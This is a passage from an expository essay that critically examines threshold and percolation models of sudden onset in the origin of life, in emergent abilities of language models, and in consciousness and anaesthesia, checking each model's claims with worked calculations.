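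In 2010 Vera Vasas, Szathmáry and Mauro Santos raised a further objection after examining a model of self-sustaining assemblies of fatty molecules. The assemblies passed on their composition so inaccurately that natural selection had almost no effect. The three argued that this counts against theories in which metabolism came before genes.

Kauffman and Roli reply by citing a 2012 paper that these three researchers wrote with Kauffman and Chrisantha Fernando. The five researchers found that a large autocatalytic network can contain smaller sets that each reproduce independently. If droplets gain or lose such sets when they divide, the sets can act somewhat like genes.

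This reply fits poorly with a sudden onset. In the networks with n = 13, Hordijk and colleagues found that irreducible RAFs, which contain no smaller RAF, had just over 4,000 kinds of molecule on average, out of about 14,000 in the largest RAF. Units that large are awkward candidates for primitive genes. Smaller ones may exist in chemistries with more catalysis or a different structure, but then the argument no longer depends on what appears at the threshold. In *Darwinian properties and their trade-offs in autocatalytic RNA reaction networks*, Ameta, Arsène and colleagues (2021) still called evolvable autocatalytic chemistry a major goal for the field.

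Chemists have built autocatalytic sets in the laboratory, including one of nine peptides and others of up to 16 catalytic RNA molecules. Computer analysis has also found autocatalytic sets of small molecules in the metabolism of 6,700 bacteria and other simple cells, though experimenters have yet to show that these sets reproduce outside the cell. These results show that autocatalytic sets are chemically possible, but not that they form in random mixtures, since the laboratory sets used selected sequences and the metabolic ones are products of evolution.

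Kauffman and Roli nevertheless conclude that life is an expected phase transition in the universe. They combine RAF theory with an equation in which existing molecules combine into new kinds, slowly at first and then explosively. Hordijk, Steel and Kauffman (2022) had studied a similar process with theory and simulations in *Autocatalytic Sets Arising in a Combinatorial Model of Chemical Evolution*. In Kauffman and Roli's equation, the number of kinds becomes infinite in a finite time, so it cannot describe a planet with a limited supply of atoms for long. The theorems explain how catalytic closure could arise, but Kauffman and Roli's definition of life also requires an enclosure, such as a fatty membrane or a pore in rock, which they add to the model without deriving it.

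Coverage of a 2026 paper by Varun Varanasi and Jun Korenaga in *Physical Review E* similarly treats a threshold as a historical event. According to *Showing the math for Earth's first and sudden spark of life* (2026), they found that the probability of a self-sustaining network rises sharply from zero to near-certainty, and they compare this to flipping a light switch after millions of years of preparation. But the probability is plotted against catalysis or molecular diversity rather than time, so how sudden the event was on Earth also depends on how fast those conditions changed and how long the first self-sustaining network took to grow.

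Kauffman and Roli propose an experiment that would test the theory more directly. Simple gases exposed to electric sparks for a month yield thousands of kinds of small molecules, and chemists could look for autocatalytic sets among them. They write that "the theory is probably wrong" if no such sets can emerge in these mixtures.

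## Sudden onset in models of thought and of AI systems

Kauffman's theory starts from definite molecules and reactions, but thought has no agreed parts. Anyone applying threshold mathematics to thought must first decide what the vertices and edges are. Researchers have tried ideas, computing processes, memories, facts and skills.

### Turing's atomic pile

Turing compared minds to systems with a critical threshold before Erdős and Rényi proved their theorem. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he was answering Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. On that view, an idea put into a machine has some effect and then dies away, like a neutron entering an atomic pile (an early nuclear reactor) that is too small to sustain a chain reaction. In a large enough pile, one neutron can start a disturbance that keeps growing. Turing suggested that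 most human minds are subcritical, because an idea presented to them produces less than one idea in reply on average. A few are supercritical and may respond with a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical too.

This is the branching process again, with ideas in place of children. If the number of ideas that each idea prompts follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1.1, a train of thought can go on for ever, but 82 per cent of ideas still start trains that die out. The pile becomes critical by growing, because a smaller share of neutrons escapes through the surface of a larger pile, whereas adding vertices to a random graph does not make it critical if the average degree stays the same.

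Turing put all animals and most people below the threshold, so the threshold separates fertile minds from less fertile ones rather than minds from mindless things. He did not consider the comparison a convincing argument, and called it one of his "recitations tending to produce belief".

### Huberman and Hogg's prediction

In 1987 Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg, of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, used the same mathematics to predict that large AI systems and models of cognition would change suddenly from disjointed parts into coherent structures once the connections between the parts passed a critical level. *Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence* (Luu, 2017) explains the models behind this prediction.

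The simplest model is a branching process in which each computing process starts z others on average. A limit on the number of generations smooths the transition at z = 1. With ten generations after the first process, the mean number of processes rises only from 7 at z = 0.9 to 19 at z = 1.1. With a hundred generations, it rises from 10 to about 150,000.

Huberman and Hogg applied this to programs that search a tree of options for a solution. Suppose every choice has ten options and a rule of thumb throws out most of the wrong ones. If the rule lets through 9 per cent of them, z is 0.9, and a solution 100 choices deep takes about 500 steps to find. If it lets through 11 per cent, the search takes about 700,000 steps. This threshold is real and useful to know about, but it concerns only how many steps a search takes. In *Where the Really Hard Problems Are* (1991), Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor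 connected the thresholds of random graphs with hard search problems more generally. The hardest cases tend to lie near the point where problems stop having solutions.

The model closest to cognition was a spreading activation network, in which an active item in memory partly activates its neighbours. Activity builds up if neighbours add it faster than it fades, but it can reach a large part of the network only if items have more than one link on average. Hogg, Huberman and Jeff Shrager simulated this with 100 items and between 20 and 100 links. The active share rose around the predicted point, though not abruptly. A network of 100 items is too small to show a sudden change, because its critical window runs from an average degree of about 0.14 to 1.86, which covers most of the simulated range of 0.4 to 2.

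The prediction does not fit how engineers now build AI systems. In a typical artificial neural network, each unit in one layer receives input from every unit in the layer before, so the wiring is far above the threshold before the network learns anything. If such a system crosses a connectivity threshold as it learns, it must do so in a graph of something other than its wiring.

### Memories as molecules

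Gabora (1998), in *Autocatalytic closure in a cognitive system*, adapted Kauffman's theory to explain how humans became able to recall memories at will. The psychologist Merlin Donald had proposed that early human minds were tied to the present moment until *Homo erectus* gained this ability about two million years ago. In Gabora's graph, memories replace molecules, and one memory reminding someone of another replaces a catalysed reaction. As memories accumulate, the number of possible associations between them grows faster than the number of memories. Past a percolation threshold, separate episodes join into a connected model of the world, or worldview.

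Suppose any two memories have a one in 10,000 chance of being associated. With 10,000 memories, each has one association on average. With 20,000, each has two, and 80 per cent of the memories belong to a single network. This assumes that a new memory is as likely as an old one to connect with any other, the same assumption that Lifson questioned in Kauffman's chemistry. If people instead link each new memory to a few similar ones, however many they already have, the average number of associations doesn't rise with the number of memories.

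Nearly twenty years later, Gabora worked out a more formal version with the mathematician Mike Steel, who helped develop RAF theory. In *Autocatalytic networks in cognition and the origin of culture* (Gabora and Steel, 2017), the food set is innate knowledge and everything the senses supply. A reaction is a change in what someone is attending to, and its catalyst is whatever prompts the change. For example, someone who sees sappy wood burn well and dry wood burn poorly may later conclude, with no fire in sight, that sap helps wood burn. Here one thought changes another without an outside stimulus. Gabora and Steel think that early minds lacked such changes and that chains of them made cumulative culture possible.

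Gabora and Steel prove that the changes that have taken place in a mind up to a given time form an RAF, a self-sustaining set whose members catalyse one another. They list the changes in order and show that each one starts from something innate, something sensed or the product of an earlier change, and that its catalyst also comes from one of these sources. The proof holds at any rate of association, even if outside stimuli prompt every change. The existence of an RAF therefore cannot distinguish the later kind of mind from the earlier one, although they describe the transition as the emergence of an RAF.

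The threshold in their theorem concerns the length of chains of thought. Items in working memory prompt new thoughts at a rate λ and drop out at a rate μ. This is the same model as Turing's pile, with a slightly different distribution of replies. If λ is less than μ, every chain dies out, and if it is half of μ, a chain has two items on average. If λ is 10 per cent above μ, one chain in eleven can go on indefinitely.

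Gabora and Steel assume the rest of the account. They suppose that the brain of *Homo erectus*, about 25 per cent larger than that of its predecessor, stored memories in more detail, and that the extra detail made associations more frequent. They do not estimate λ or μ. They define a set of memories as integrated if a chain of associations can connect any two of them, but they do not prove that such a set appears when λ passes μ. They also state that they are not offering a theory of consciousness and that the model contains no mechanism for awareness.

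### A language with known structure

Since 2022 the argument has mostly been about large language models, AI systems that learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. That year Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes one proposed explanation, that an ability appears exactly when a graph of learned regularities percolates.

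Nobody knows what that graph is for ordinary text, so Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) invented a language for *A Percolation Model of Emergence*. It had 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided into ten separate classes, and a property could describe only entities of its own class. They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on sentences from this language.

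In their graph, an edge joins an entity to a property if the two appear together in the training data. Suppose the data include the facts that men walk, men are tall and lawyers are tall. The path from "lawyer" through "tall" and "man" to "walk" might then let a model infer that lawyers walk, though "lawyer" and "walk" never appear together in the data. Lubana and colleagues propose that a model begins to generalise in this way when a giant component forms.

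With E entities, K properties and edge probability p, a search from one entity finds about pK properties, and each of these leads to about pE more entities. The number of entities therefore multiplies by p²EK each round. This factor equals 1 at the threshold, p = 1/√(EK), or about 4,000 observed pairs in this language. The number of observed pairs grows during training, so four times as many properties should delay the onset by a factor of two.

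The delay had this form when Lubana and colleagues measured how often the models' own sentences gave entities valid properties, but not when the models had to put scrambled sentences in order. In that task, quadrupling the number of properties delayed the onset by a factor of eight, and with twice as many entities the factor was closer to sixteen. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for this.

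The successful test is weaker than it looks, because it checks how the onset moves but not where it lies. Lubana and colleagues mention that the threshold for telling the classes apart scales in the same way, so the square root is not specific to the giant component. The most sudden improvement came after about 1,000 training steps, when the models went from almost never matching subjects, verbs and objects correctly to always doing so, but the timing of this jump did not depend on the number of properties. The percolation model describes a later bend in the curve, followed by slow growth to between 30 and 35 per cent correct. This growth is not a sudden onset, though it suits a continuous transition and exceeds what memorised pairs could account for.

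This graph would also be hard to apply to ordinary language, where classes share properties. Lawyers and telephones can both be old, and that one property puts them in the same component. A model that treated every pair in a component as valid would then count "walking" as a valid property of telephones, because lawyers can walk.

### Graphs of skills

*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (Nayak and Varshney, 2024) instead uses a graph of skills. In its model, a system learns concepts from texts, and these concepts let it acquire skills at successive levels of difficulty. An edge joins two skills of the same level if the system has the prerequisites for both and the training texts have combined them often enough. Nayak and Varshney treat each level as an Erdős–Rényi random graph, so a level with S skills has its threshold at an edge probability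 of p = 1/S.

They also assume that combining skills is transitive, so a system that can combine A with B and B with C can also combine A with C. This assumption gives components their meaning, but it is doubtful for long chains. If γ is the giant component's share of the skills, a task that needs m skills succeeds with probability at least γ^m.

| Average links per skill | Giant component's share | Success if a task needs two skills | Success if it needs five |
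|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 18% | 3% | 0.02% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 34% | 7% |
| 2 | 80% | 64% | 32% |
| 3 | 94% | 88% | 74% |

Under this formula, a five-skill task is still almost impossible just after the giant component appears. Success reaches 50 per cent at about 2.35 links per skill, where nothing special happens to the graph. A researcher who saw the score rise sharply there would be wrong to infer that a giant component had just formed.

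In Nayak and Varshney's plots, success rises in a step as model size increases. Part of that sharpness comes from their rule for drawing edges. In their example, the most advanced skills need about 1,100 separate connections through concepts before an edge joins them, and a cut-off on a large count is enough to produce a sharp threshold. Tasks that mix skills of many levels give a smooth curve, and tasks whose skills fall into a few separate groups of levels give a staircase. Nayak and Varshney infer that performance may rise again after a plateau, but they calculated these curves from chosen settings and did not test them on language models. Because the framework can produce a step, a smooth curve or a staircase, it is hard to refute unless someone measures the skills and their links independently.

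### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many sudden abilities were a mirage produced by the way researchers scored them. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, scores 11 per cent. At 90 per cent per token it scores 35 per cent, and at 99 per cent it scores 90 per cent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual contrast, in which exact-match scores jump while the probability of each correct token improves smoothly with scale.

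A theorem in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) shows more generally that a pass-or-fail score can jump even if the underlying quantity rises in arbitrarily small steps. The cut-off for the largest component's share of a random graph produced the same kind of jump.

The objection applies especially to Nayak and Varshney's model, because γ^m has the same form as the score for a ten-token answer. They accept that the choice of score matters, but reply that a real transition in the ability to combine skills can lie behind the score, and they assume this in their model.

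Lubana and colleagues reply that a smooth score can also mislead. If the correct sum is 21, the answers 22 and 11 each have one digit that is off by one, so a digit-based score rates them equally, even though 22 is off by 1 and 11 is off by 10. Partial credit makes a curve smoother, but it measures progress only if it is given for steps that bring the model closer to doing the task.

The scoring objection also leaves some cases unexplained. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier study of 34 transformers that used a continuous measure, the amount by which a model's predictions improve as it reads further into a text. In every model with more than one layer, this measure rose abruptly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that scoring accounts for some reported jumps but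 not all, and that as of November 2026 it was unclear which of the rest reflect a change in a model's internal workings.

### Two kinds of outcome

Most graphs of ability against model size show a single training run for each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers, varying only the random choices made in training. The models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. As model size increased, the proportion of successes rose mostly gradually, while the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced the pass-or-fail score with a continuous measure of error.

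They found the same split in a language model with half a billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They reset its last layers in 80 different ways and retrained it on a mixture that included multiple-choice questions. One group of models scored near zero, and the other scored at or above 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing. The groups differed mainly because the second had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, so a model's score can jump sharply when it learns something as simple as how to format its answers.

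These results suggest real jumps in individual models. The results fall into two separate groups with little between them, which is more typical of the 3-core near its threshold. They do not look like the giant component, whose share of the vertices hardly varies between large random graphs with the same average degree.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for a cause of sudden onset inside the models. They used language models of five sizes, with ten training runs of each, and tested simple abilities such as continuing a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the correct next token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between two saved versions of the model, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The timing of this rise varied from run to run, and it came earlier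 on average in larger models.

The jump came when certain attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select which earlier tokens to use, settled on a useful pattern. To continue the sequence, one head had to attend to the previous token while another found the token to copy. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the later attention patterns of 16 heads into the version of the model saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability. In a simpler artificial task, adding a bias toward the right pattern made learning smooth and almost immediate. The delay and the jump therefore came from how hard it was to find a few patterns that work together, rather than from many learned facts joining into a giant component.

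### Reasoning with fewer links

In another recent model, structure emerges as connections weaken rather than form. In *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing*, Hu, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied the training that teaches language models to reason at length by rewarding only correct final answers. They represent reasoning as a random walk through a network of states. Before this training, each state has many possible next steps, so the network is densely connected but the walk seldom reaches the answer. Training strengthens the successful routes and weakens the others, until most states have one likely next step and the routes converge like streams into a river.

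Hu and colleagues could observe this directly only in a tiny transformer that solved a sliding puzzle with 120 positions, where the number of distinct states shrank about tenfold during training. For a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, they rely on similar changes over time in its success and the length of its answers.

A calculation shows why fewer links can help. If each state has three equally likely exits and only one route of ten steps leads to the answer, the question and answer are already connected, but a walk succeeds only once in about 59,000 attempts. If training raises the probability of the right exit to 99 per cent at each step, the walk succeeds about nine times in ten.

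## Consciousness modelled as a connected network

Several researchers have applied connectivity thresholds to consciousness. The wiring of mapped nervous systems is already far above the threshold, so these models mostly concern how easily information passes between parts of the brain at a given moment.

### The workspace as a giant component

In the 1980s the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that the brain consists of many specialised processors that work unconsciously and in parallel. According to his global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to the other processors.

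Wallace (2005), in *A modular network treatment of Baars’ Global Workspace consciousness model*, turned this theory into a random graph. The vertices are the unconscious modules. An edge joins two modules while they share a fixed amount of information, which Wallace calls cross-talk. If there are M modules and aM/2 random edges, a is the average degree, and for a > 1 the giant component's share of the modules is

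g(a) = 1 + W(−ae^(−a))/a,

where W is the Lambert function, the solution of W(x)e^(W(x)) = x. This is the equation S = 1 − e^(−cS) solved for S, with a in place of c. Wallace identifies the giant component with the global workspace, which therefore comes into being at a = 1.

The formula gives only the size of the workspace. To describe what the workspace can do, Wallace gives each module a "language", which consists of the meaningful sequences of signals that make the module respond. The faster the number of these sequences grows with their length, the richer the language. He assumes that the workspace's own language becomes richer as g increases, and lists several possible formulas for this without deriving any. Wallace brings consciousness into the model by identifying the giant component with the workspace, a step that the calculation does not help to justify.

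Whether the modules are above the threshold also depends on how much shared information counts as an edge. Suppose there are 1,000 modules, and the amount of information shared by each pair follows an exponential distribution. If an edge requires 6.9 times the average amount, each module has one edge on average. Lowering the requirement by a tenth doubles the average to two edges, and about 80 per cent of the modules then belong to the workspace, although nothing in the brain has changed.

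Wallace's boldest claim is that some highly clustered networks cannot support consciousness however many links they have. He infers this from a formula by Erik Volz that puts the threshold at 1/(1 − C − C²), where C is the proportion of connected triples of vertices that form triangles. The threshold is 1.6 at C = 0.3 and 4 at C = 0.5, and once C reaches 0.618 no number of edges is enough. Wallace sees implications for the evolution of consciousness and the nature of sleep.

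However, the formula holds only for a particular family of random networks. If a network has 10,000 groups of 101 modules, with every pair within each group linked and 10,000 random links between groups, C is above 0.999, yet about 80 per cent of the modules belong to a single component.

Wallace also cites brain scans in which the number of links per site followed a power law with an exponent of about 2.1. He argues that because this exponent is greater than 2, the workspace does not take over the whole brain, so the heart keeps beating and people can walk without thinking about it. But in a random network with this exponent and a minimum degree of one, the giant component contains about 93 per cent of the vertices, which is hard to reconcile with Wallace's remark that most mental functions hardly ever enter the workspace.

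Wallace admits that the brain's modular structure is "of course, not random". He starts with random links because nobody knows how the cross-talk arises. He agrees with the ecologist E. C. Pielou that such models are useful for raising questions rather than answering them. He suggests that brain imaging could distinguish between versions of his model, but does not test it.

### One parameter for anaesthesia

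In *Percolation Model of Sensory Transmission and Loss of Consciousness Under General Anesthesia* (2015), Zhou, Mowrey and colleagues simulated a signal travelling through the brain. The signal enters at one node, which represents the thalamus, a relay for sensory signals, and spreads through layers that represent the cortex. In one version, each node branches into four, so the fifth layer has 256 nodes. Partly random links connect the nodes within each layer.

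A single number p controls how easily signals pass, and lowering it represents deeper anaesthesia. For each one-way link, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1. The link's weight is close to 1 if this number is well above 1 − p and close to 0 if it is well below, so roughly a fraction p of the links are open. Each node's activity is a weighted average of its inputs and its own recent activity. The program redraws the weights periodically to imitate receptors shutting down and recovering.

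Zhou and colleagues compared the output with electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. The model reproduced four changes that clinicians see as anaesthesia deepens:

- The waveforms change, and at p = 0.2 they consist of bursts separated by silence.
- Power shifts to lower frequencies, especially as p falls from 0.5 to 0.3.
- Different parts of the cortex synchronise.
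- Power in some frequency bands moves toward the front of the brain.

Earlier models had mostly explained such features one at a time. But the shift toward the front appeared only when Zhou and colleagues made feedback links stronger than feedforward links (ten times stronger in the run they show). The result therefore depends on the relative strength of these links as well as on p.

They measured how well the signal gets through by comparing the distribution of values at the input with the distribution at a randomly chosen output node, and expressed the difference as a loss of zero to eight bits. This loss, their order parameter, drops steeply as p rises past about 0.3.

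Zhou and colleagues illustrated the change with a portrait of Albert Einstein in 256 shades of grey, which takes eight bits per pixel. For a loss of k bits, the program picked each pixel's shade at random from 2^k candidates, one of them correct, so a pixel is right about once in 256 times when eight bits are lost and once in four when two are lost. They report that a discernible image emerges between p = 0.30 and p = 0.32, though a caption in their paper puts the change between 0.32 and 0.34. Physics World's *Do general anaesthetics trigger a phase transition in the brain?* (2015) describes a barely discernible head at 0.32 and an unmistakable Einstein at 0.38.

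The branching layers alone would not produce such a steep change. In a bare tree with four branches at each node, the chance that a signal reaches at least one of the 256 outputs, four steps away, is 21 per cent at p = 0.2, 53 per cent at 0.3 and 78 per cent at 0.4. The rest of the steepness must come from other features of the model, such as the links within layers and the redrawing of weights, or from the way the loss is measured.

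The order parameter measures lost signal, and one could calculate it just as well for a noisy telephone network. Only the person looking at the output recognises Einstein in it. Zhou and colleagues interpret the result in terms of consciousness because the steep curve resembles the abrupt loss of consciousness under anaesthesia. They call their measure a surrogate for access to information, and say it is "tempting to speculate" that a single connectivity parameter also governs the change in real brains. The physicist Peter McClintock told Physics World that the work will be of practical use only if someone finds a way to measure p. Neither he nor Jamie Sleigh, who built an earlier model of anaesthesia, thought that the work explains why there is experience at all.

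### Activity that sustains itself

Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and others developed Baars's theory into a model of nerve cells. In their version, a strong enough stimulus triggers self-sustaining activity that spreads through the workspace. They call this ignition and describe it as all-or-none.

*The signatures of conscious access and phenomenology* (Tagliazucchi, 2017) simulates ignition on a map of 998 regions of the human cortex, based on scans of five men. A region becomes active if the total weight of its links to active regions exceeds a threshold. It then stops responding, and at each later step it has a one in ten chance of recovering. Depending on the threshold, activity that starts in one sensory region either dies out or continues indefinitely. Tagliazucchi identifies conscious access with continuing activity and treats experience as a separate matter.

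Tagliazucchi used Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory to address experience. The theory uses a quantity called Φ to indicate how conscious a system is. Φ measures how much information the system generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate separately. Tagliazucchi found that an approximate version of Φ was highest when activity could only just sustain itself. He had to merge the 998 regions into six modules to calculate it.

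*Evolutionary Advantages of Stimulus-Driven EEG Phase Transitions in the Upper Cortical Layers* (Kozma, Baars and Geld, 2021) combines global workspace theory with a related approach called neuropercolation. In the paper's basic model, each cell on a square grid is linked to its four neighbours and may also have a few random links to distant cells. A cell is active at the next step if at least k of the cells linked to it are active now. All the cells eventually become active if the starting share of active cells is above a critical value, and inactive if it is below that value.

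For example, if each cell is linked only to its four neighbours and k is 2, the critical share is about 23 per cent. A starting share of 25 per cent grows at every step, while one of 20 per cent shrinks. Adding long-distance links lowers the critical share. The proof treats the cells linked to any given cell as a random sample of the whole grid, which is an approximation.

Kozma and colleagues connect this model to EEG patterns in which large areas of the cortex synchronise for about 100 milliseconds. The pattern then collapses for 10 to 20 milliseconds, and a new one spreads rapidly from a single spot. They interpret this spread as the broadcast in Baars's theory. On this view, a waking brain crosses a threshold about ten times a second, so the threshold doesn't separate brains with minds from those without. Kozma and colleagues say extensive further experiments are needed to confirm or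 reject the idea that phase transitions play a key role in consciousness.

Popiel, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2020), in *The Emergence of Integrated Information, Complexity, and ‘Consciousness’ at Criticality*, studied Φ in the Ising model of a magnet. They simulated 159 networks of five nodes each, with every node linked to every other at random strengths. They varied the temperature, which sets the amount of random noise, and kept the links fixed. The fluctuations of Φ and of the magnetization both peaked at a temperature of 1.8. They concluded that "consciousness", defined as Φ, undergoes a phase transition.

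A network with five nodes has only 32 states and cannot have a phase transition in the strict sense. Popiel and colleagues ran the magnetic model with up to 250 nodes, but calculating Φ at that size would take far too much computation. *Integrated Information in the Thermodynamic Limit* (2019) examines modified measures that can be tracked as a network grows very large. Φ can be high well below the critical temperature, so a high value does not show that a system is near its critical point.

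*Criticality as a Determinant of Integrated Information Φ in Human Brain Networks* (Kim and Lee, 2019) used a large-scale brain model and EEGs from people at various levels of anaesthesia. According to Popiel and colleagues, it found that closeness to a critical point correlated with a proxy for Φ. Researchers are still studying where the brain lies relative to such a point. *How the brain dances across critical boundaries* (Sederberg, 2026) explains that models tuned to a critical point miss occasional large reorganisations in the brain's patterns of connectivity. A new study accounts for these reorganisations by adding a control signal that acts on the brain near that point.

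### Losing and regaining consciousness

All these models would be more persuasive if consciousness came and went suddenly. Zhou and colleagues point out that people lose consciousness within a very narrow range of anaesthetic concentrations, and that this range varies little between individuals or even between species.

The evidence for this is usually a dose–response curve, which plots the share of a group that has stopped responding against the dose. A steep curve shows that the members have similar thresholds, but it doesn't show how abruptly any of them changes. The curve is steep if a hundred people all lose consciousness gradually but stop responding at about the same dose, and shallow if they all lose consciousness abruptly but at very different doses.

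Steep curves also occur where consciousness plays little part. Anaesthetists rate the strength of a gas by the concentration at which half of patients don't move when a surgeon cuts the skin. About 1.3 times that concentration keeps nearly all of them still. Ira Rampil and colleagues found in 1993 that the corresponding concentration for rats hardly changed when the forebrain was no longer involved, so the steepness of this curve is weak evidence about consciousness.

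The doses at which individuals lose and regain consciousness are more informative. *A Conserved Behavioral State Barrier Impedes Transitions between Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness and Wakefulness*, a 2010 study of flies and mice, found that animals lose wakefulness at higher anaesthetic concentrations than those at which they regain it. The researchers called this resistance to change neural inertia. As *The Inert Brain* explains, a person whose dose lies between the two values may be awake or anaesthetised, depending on which state came first. For instance, someone who goes under at 10 units and wakes at 7 could be in either state at 8.

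A random graph has no such memory, because removing edges reverses its growth. Apart from a brief memory of recent activity, the output of Zhou and colleagues' model also depends only on the current value of p, so the model does not explain why the two doses differ. A first-order transition could produce this difference, and so could activity that sustains itself at a level too low to have started it.

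Part of the difference may arise simply because the drug's concentration in the brain lags behind its concentration in the blood. The brain's concentration is lower than the blood's while the dose is rising and higher while it is falling. The two thresholds, when measured in the blood, would therefore differ even if the brain had only one. *Mechanisms of hysteresis in human brain networks* notes that researchers long explained the difference in this way.

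This lag probably doesn't fully explain the gap. In the 2010 study, mutations in single genes widened or removed the gap without any obvious effect on how the animals absorbed or broke down the drug. *Development and validation of brain target controlled infusion of propofol in mice* adds that interfering with the arousal signals orexin and noradrenaline affects waking much more than going under. It reports only "some evidence" for neural inertia in humans. According to *General Anesthesia*, the size of the gap may also differ between drugs. These experiments measure responsiveness, and a person who doesn't respond may still be dreaming.

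### Whether seeing is all-or-none

If ignition is all-or-none, a waking person should either see a stimulus or miss it. Wallace's workspace, however, grows continuously from zero, like the giant component in a random graph, so it allows partial awareness.

Claire Sergent and Dehaene tested this in 2004 using the attentional blink. When two targets appear in a rapid stream of images, people often miss the second if it follows the first by a few tenths of a second. In *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?*, the second target was a word, and participants rated its visibility on a continuous scale. They used the scale in an all-or-none way, either identifying a word shown during the blink just as well as one shown outside it or not detecting it at all.

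Dehaene (2026) presented EEG results from a follow-up study in a lecture at the Collège de France. Early responses in the visual cortex, at 96 and 180 milliseconds, were the same for seen and unseen words, but the responses diverged suddenly at around 270 milliseconds. Dehaene describes the later waves, at 436 and 576 milliseconds, as all-or-none. *Stimulus-driven and behavior-driving activity along the cortical auditory hierarchy* describes another EEG study in which brain activity split into two courses from about 250 to 300 milliseconds. Averages for "seen" and "unseen" trials can show when responses diverge, but they cannot show by themselves that there are only two states, because sorting trials into two groups produces two averages even if awareness varies continuously.

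Other experiments found intermediate ratings. *Modelling visibility judgments using models of decision confidence* reviews them and notes that Sergent and Dehaene's own participants gave such ratings when other images masked the words. Nieuwenhuis and de Kleijn later found them during the attentional blink too. Masked shapes, moving dots and faint stripes also produced intermediate ratings, though masked numbers mostly did not. Overgaard (2006), in *Is conscious perception gradual or dichotomous?*, compared ways of asking people what they saw, since the form of the report might influence the answer. Kiefer and Kammer (2017), in *The Emergence of Visual Awareness*, suggested that the conflicting results may reflect real differences between tasks and masks.

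Some of the evidence for a dichotomy has another explanation. In a version of the attentional blink with coloured squares, participants reported the colours. When the second square came soon after the first, random guesses became more common, but the remaining answers were about as precise as before. The experimenters concluded that awareness was all-or-none. *Theory of Neural Coding Predicts an Upper Bound* shows that a gradually weakening signal can produce the same pattern, because the statistic meant to measure precision was already close to its limit.

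*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025) reports five studies of people who said they had not noticed an unexpected object while they were attending to something else. As a group, they still did better than chance at reporting its location, colour or shape, and they tended to say they had noticed nothing when they were unsure. The researchers take this as a sign that awareness is graded, though unconscious processing could also explain the correct guesses.

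In *Gradedness of gist perception with scenes depends on concurrent task load* (August 2026), Kumar and Srinivasan reported two experiments on whether attention affects how gradual awareness is. In the first, 33 volunteers saw a scene for a tenth of a second at one of eight contrasts between 3 and 24 per cent. They identified a letter among other letters, judged whether the scene was indoors or outdoors, and rated on a four-point scale how clearly they had seen it. The letter task was either easy or hard.

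Kumar and Srinivasan analysed 25 of the volunteers and excluded eight whose data did not fit the curves. The fitted curves imply that the average rating rose from a tenth to nine-tenths of its range over about 8 percentage points of contrast when the letter task was easy, and over about 13 when it was hard. In the second experiment, which added visual noise to the scenes, the rise was also more gradual with the hard task.

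A gradual rise in the average rating does not prove that awareness is graded. Suppose at some contrast a person sees the scene fairly clearly half the time, rating it 3, and not at all the other half, rating it 1. The average is 2, the same as if every trial produced a brief glimpse. Researchers therefore also need to look at how often people choose each rating, as Kumar and Srinivasan did.

Even a single rating can be ambiguous. *Unconscious categorization of sub-millisecond complex images* points out that someone who reports a "brief glimpse" may have been faintly aware of the image, or fully aware of having had only a glimpse. Supporters of the workspace theory have proposed that colour, shape and meaning can each become conscious separately. If each did so abruptly but at a different contrast, people would report that the scene gradually became clearer. The all-or-none theory can therefore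 accommodate graded reports, but this makes it harder to test.

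## Whether mental properties meet the theorems' conditions

The threshold theorems apply to any network that meets their conditions, so in principle they could apply to a brain. Suppose the property in question is being conscious, and that at any given moment a brain either has it or lacks it. Two general theorems would then be relevant. Bollobás and Thomason's guarantees that a threshold exists, and Friedgut and Kalai's guarantees that the transition is narrow. Between them they need five premises:

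| Premise | For a threshold to exist | For the transition to be narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Only the pattern of links matters | needed | needed |
| Adding a link never removes the property | needed | needed |
| The parts are interchangeable | not needed | needed |
| Links are independent and one number controls them all | needed | needed |
| The network is very large | not needed | needed |

### Whether only the links matter

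Anaesthetics change how signals pass through the brain without rewiring it. *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity* (Sacha, Tesler and colleagues, 2025) explains that propofol prolongs inhibitory signals and ketamine shortens excitatory ones. It models a small piece of cortex as a random graph of 10,000 neurons with a connection probability of 0.05, which gives each neuron about 500 inputs. When inhibitory signals fade with a time constant of 5 milliseconds, a brief stimulus can start self-sustaining activity. At 7 milliseconds the activity dies out, although the connections are the same.

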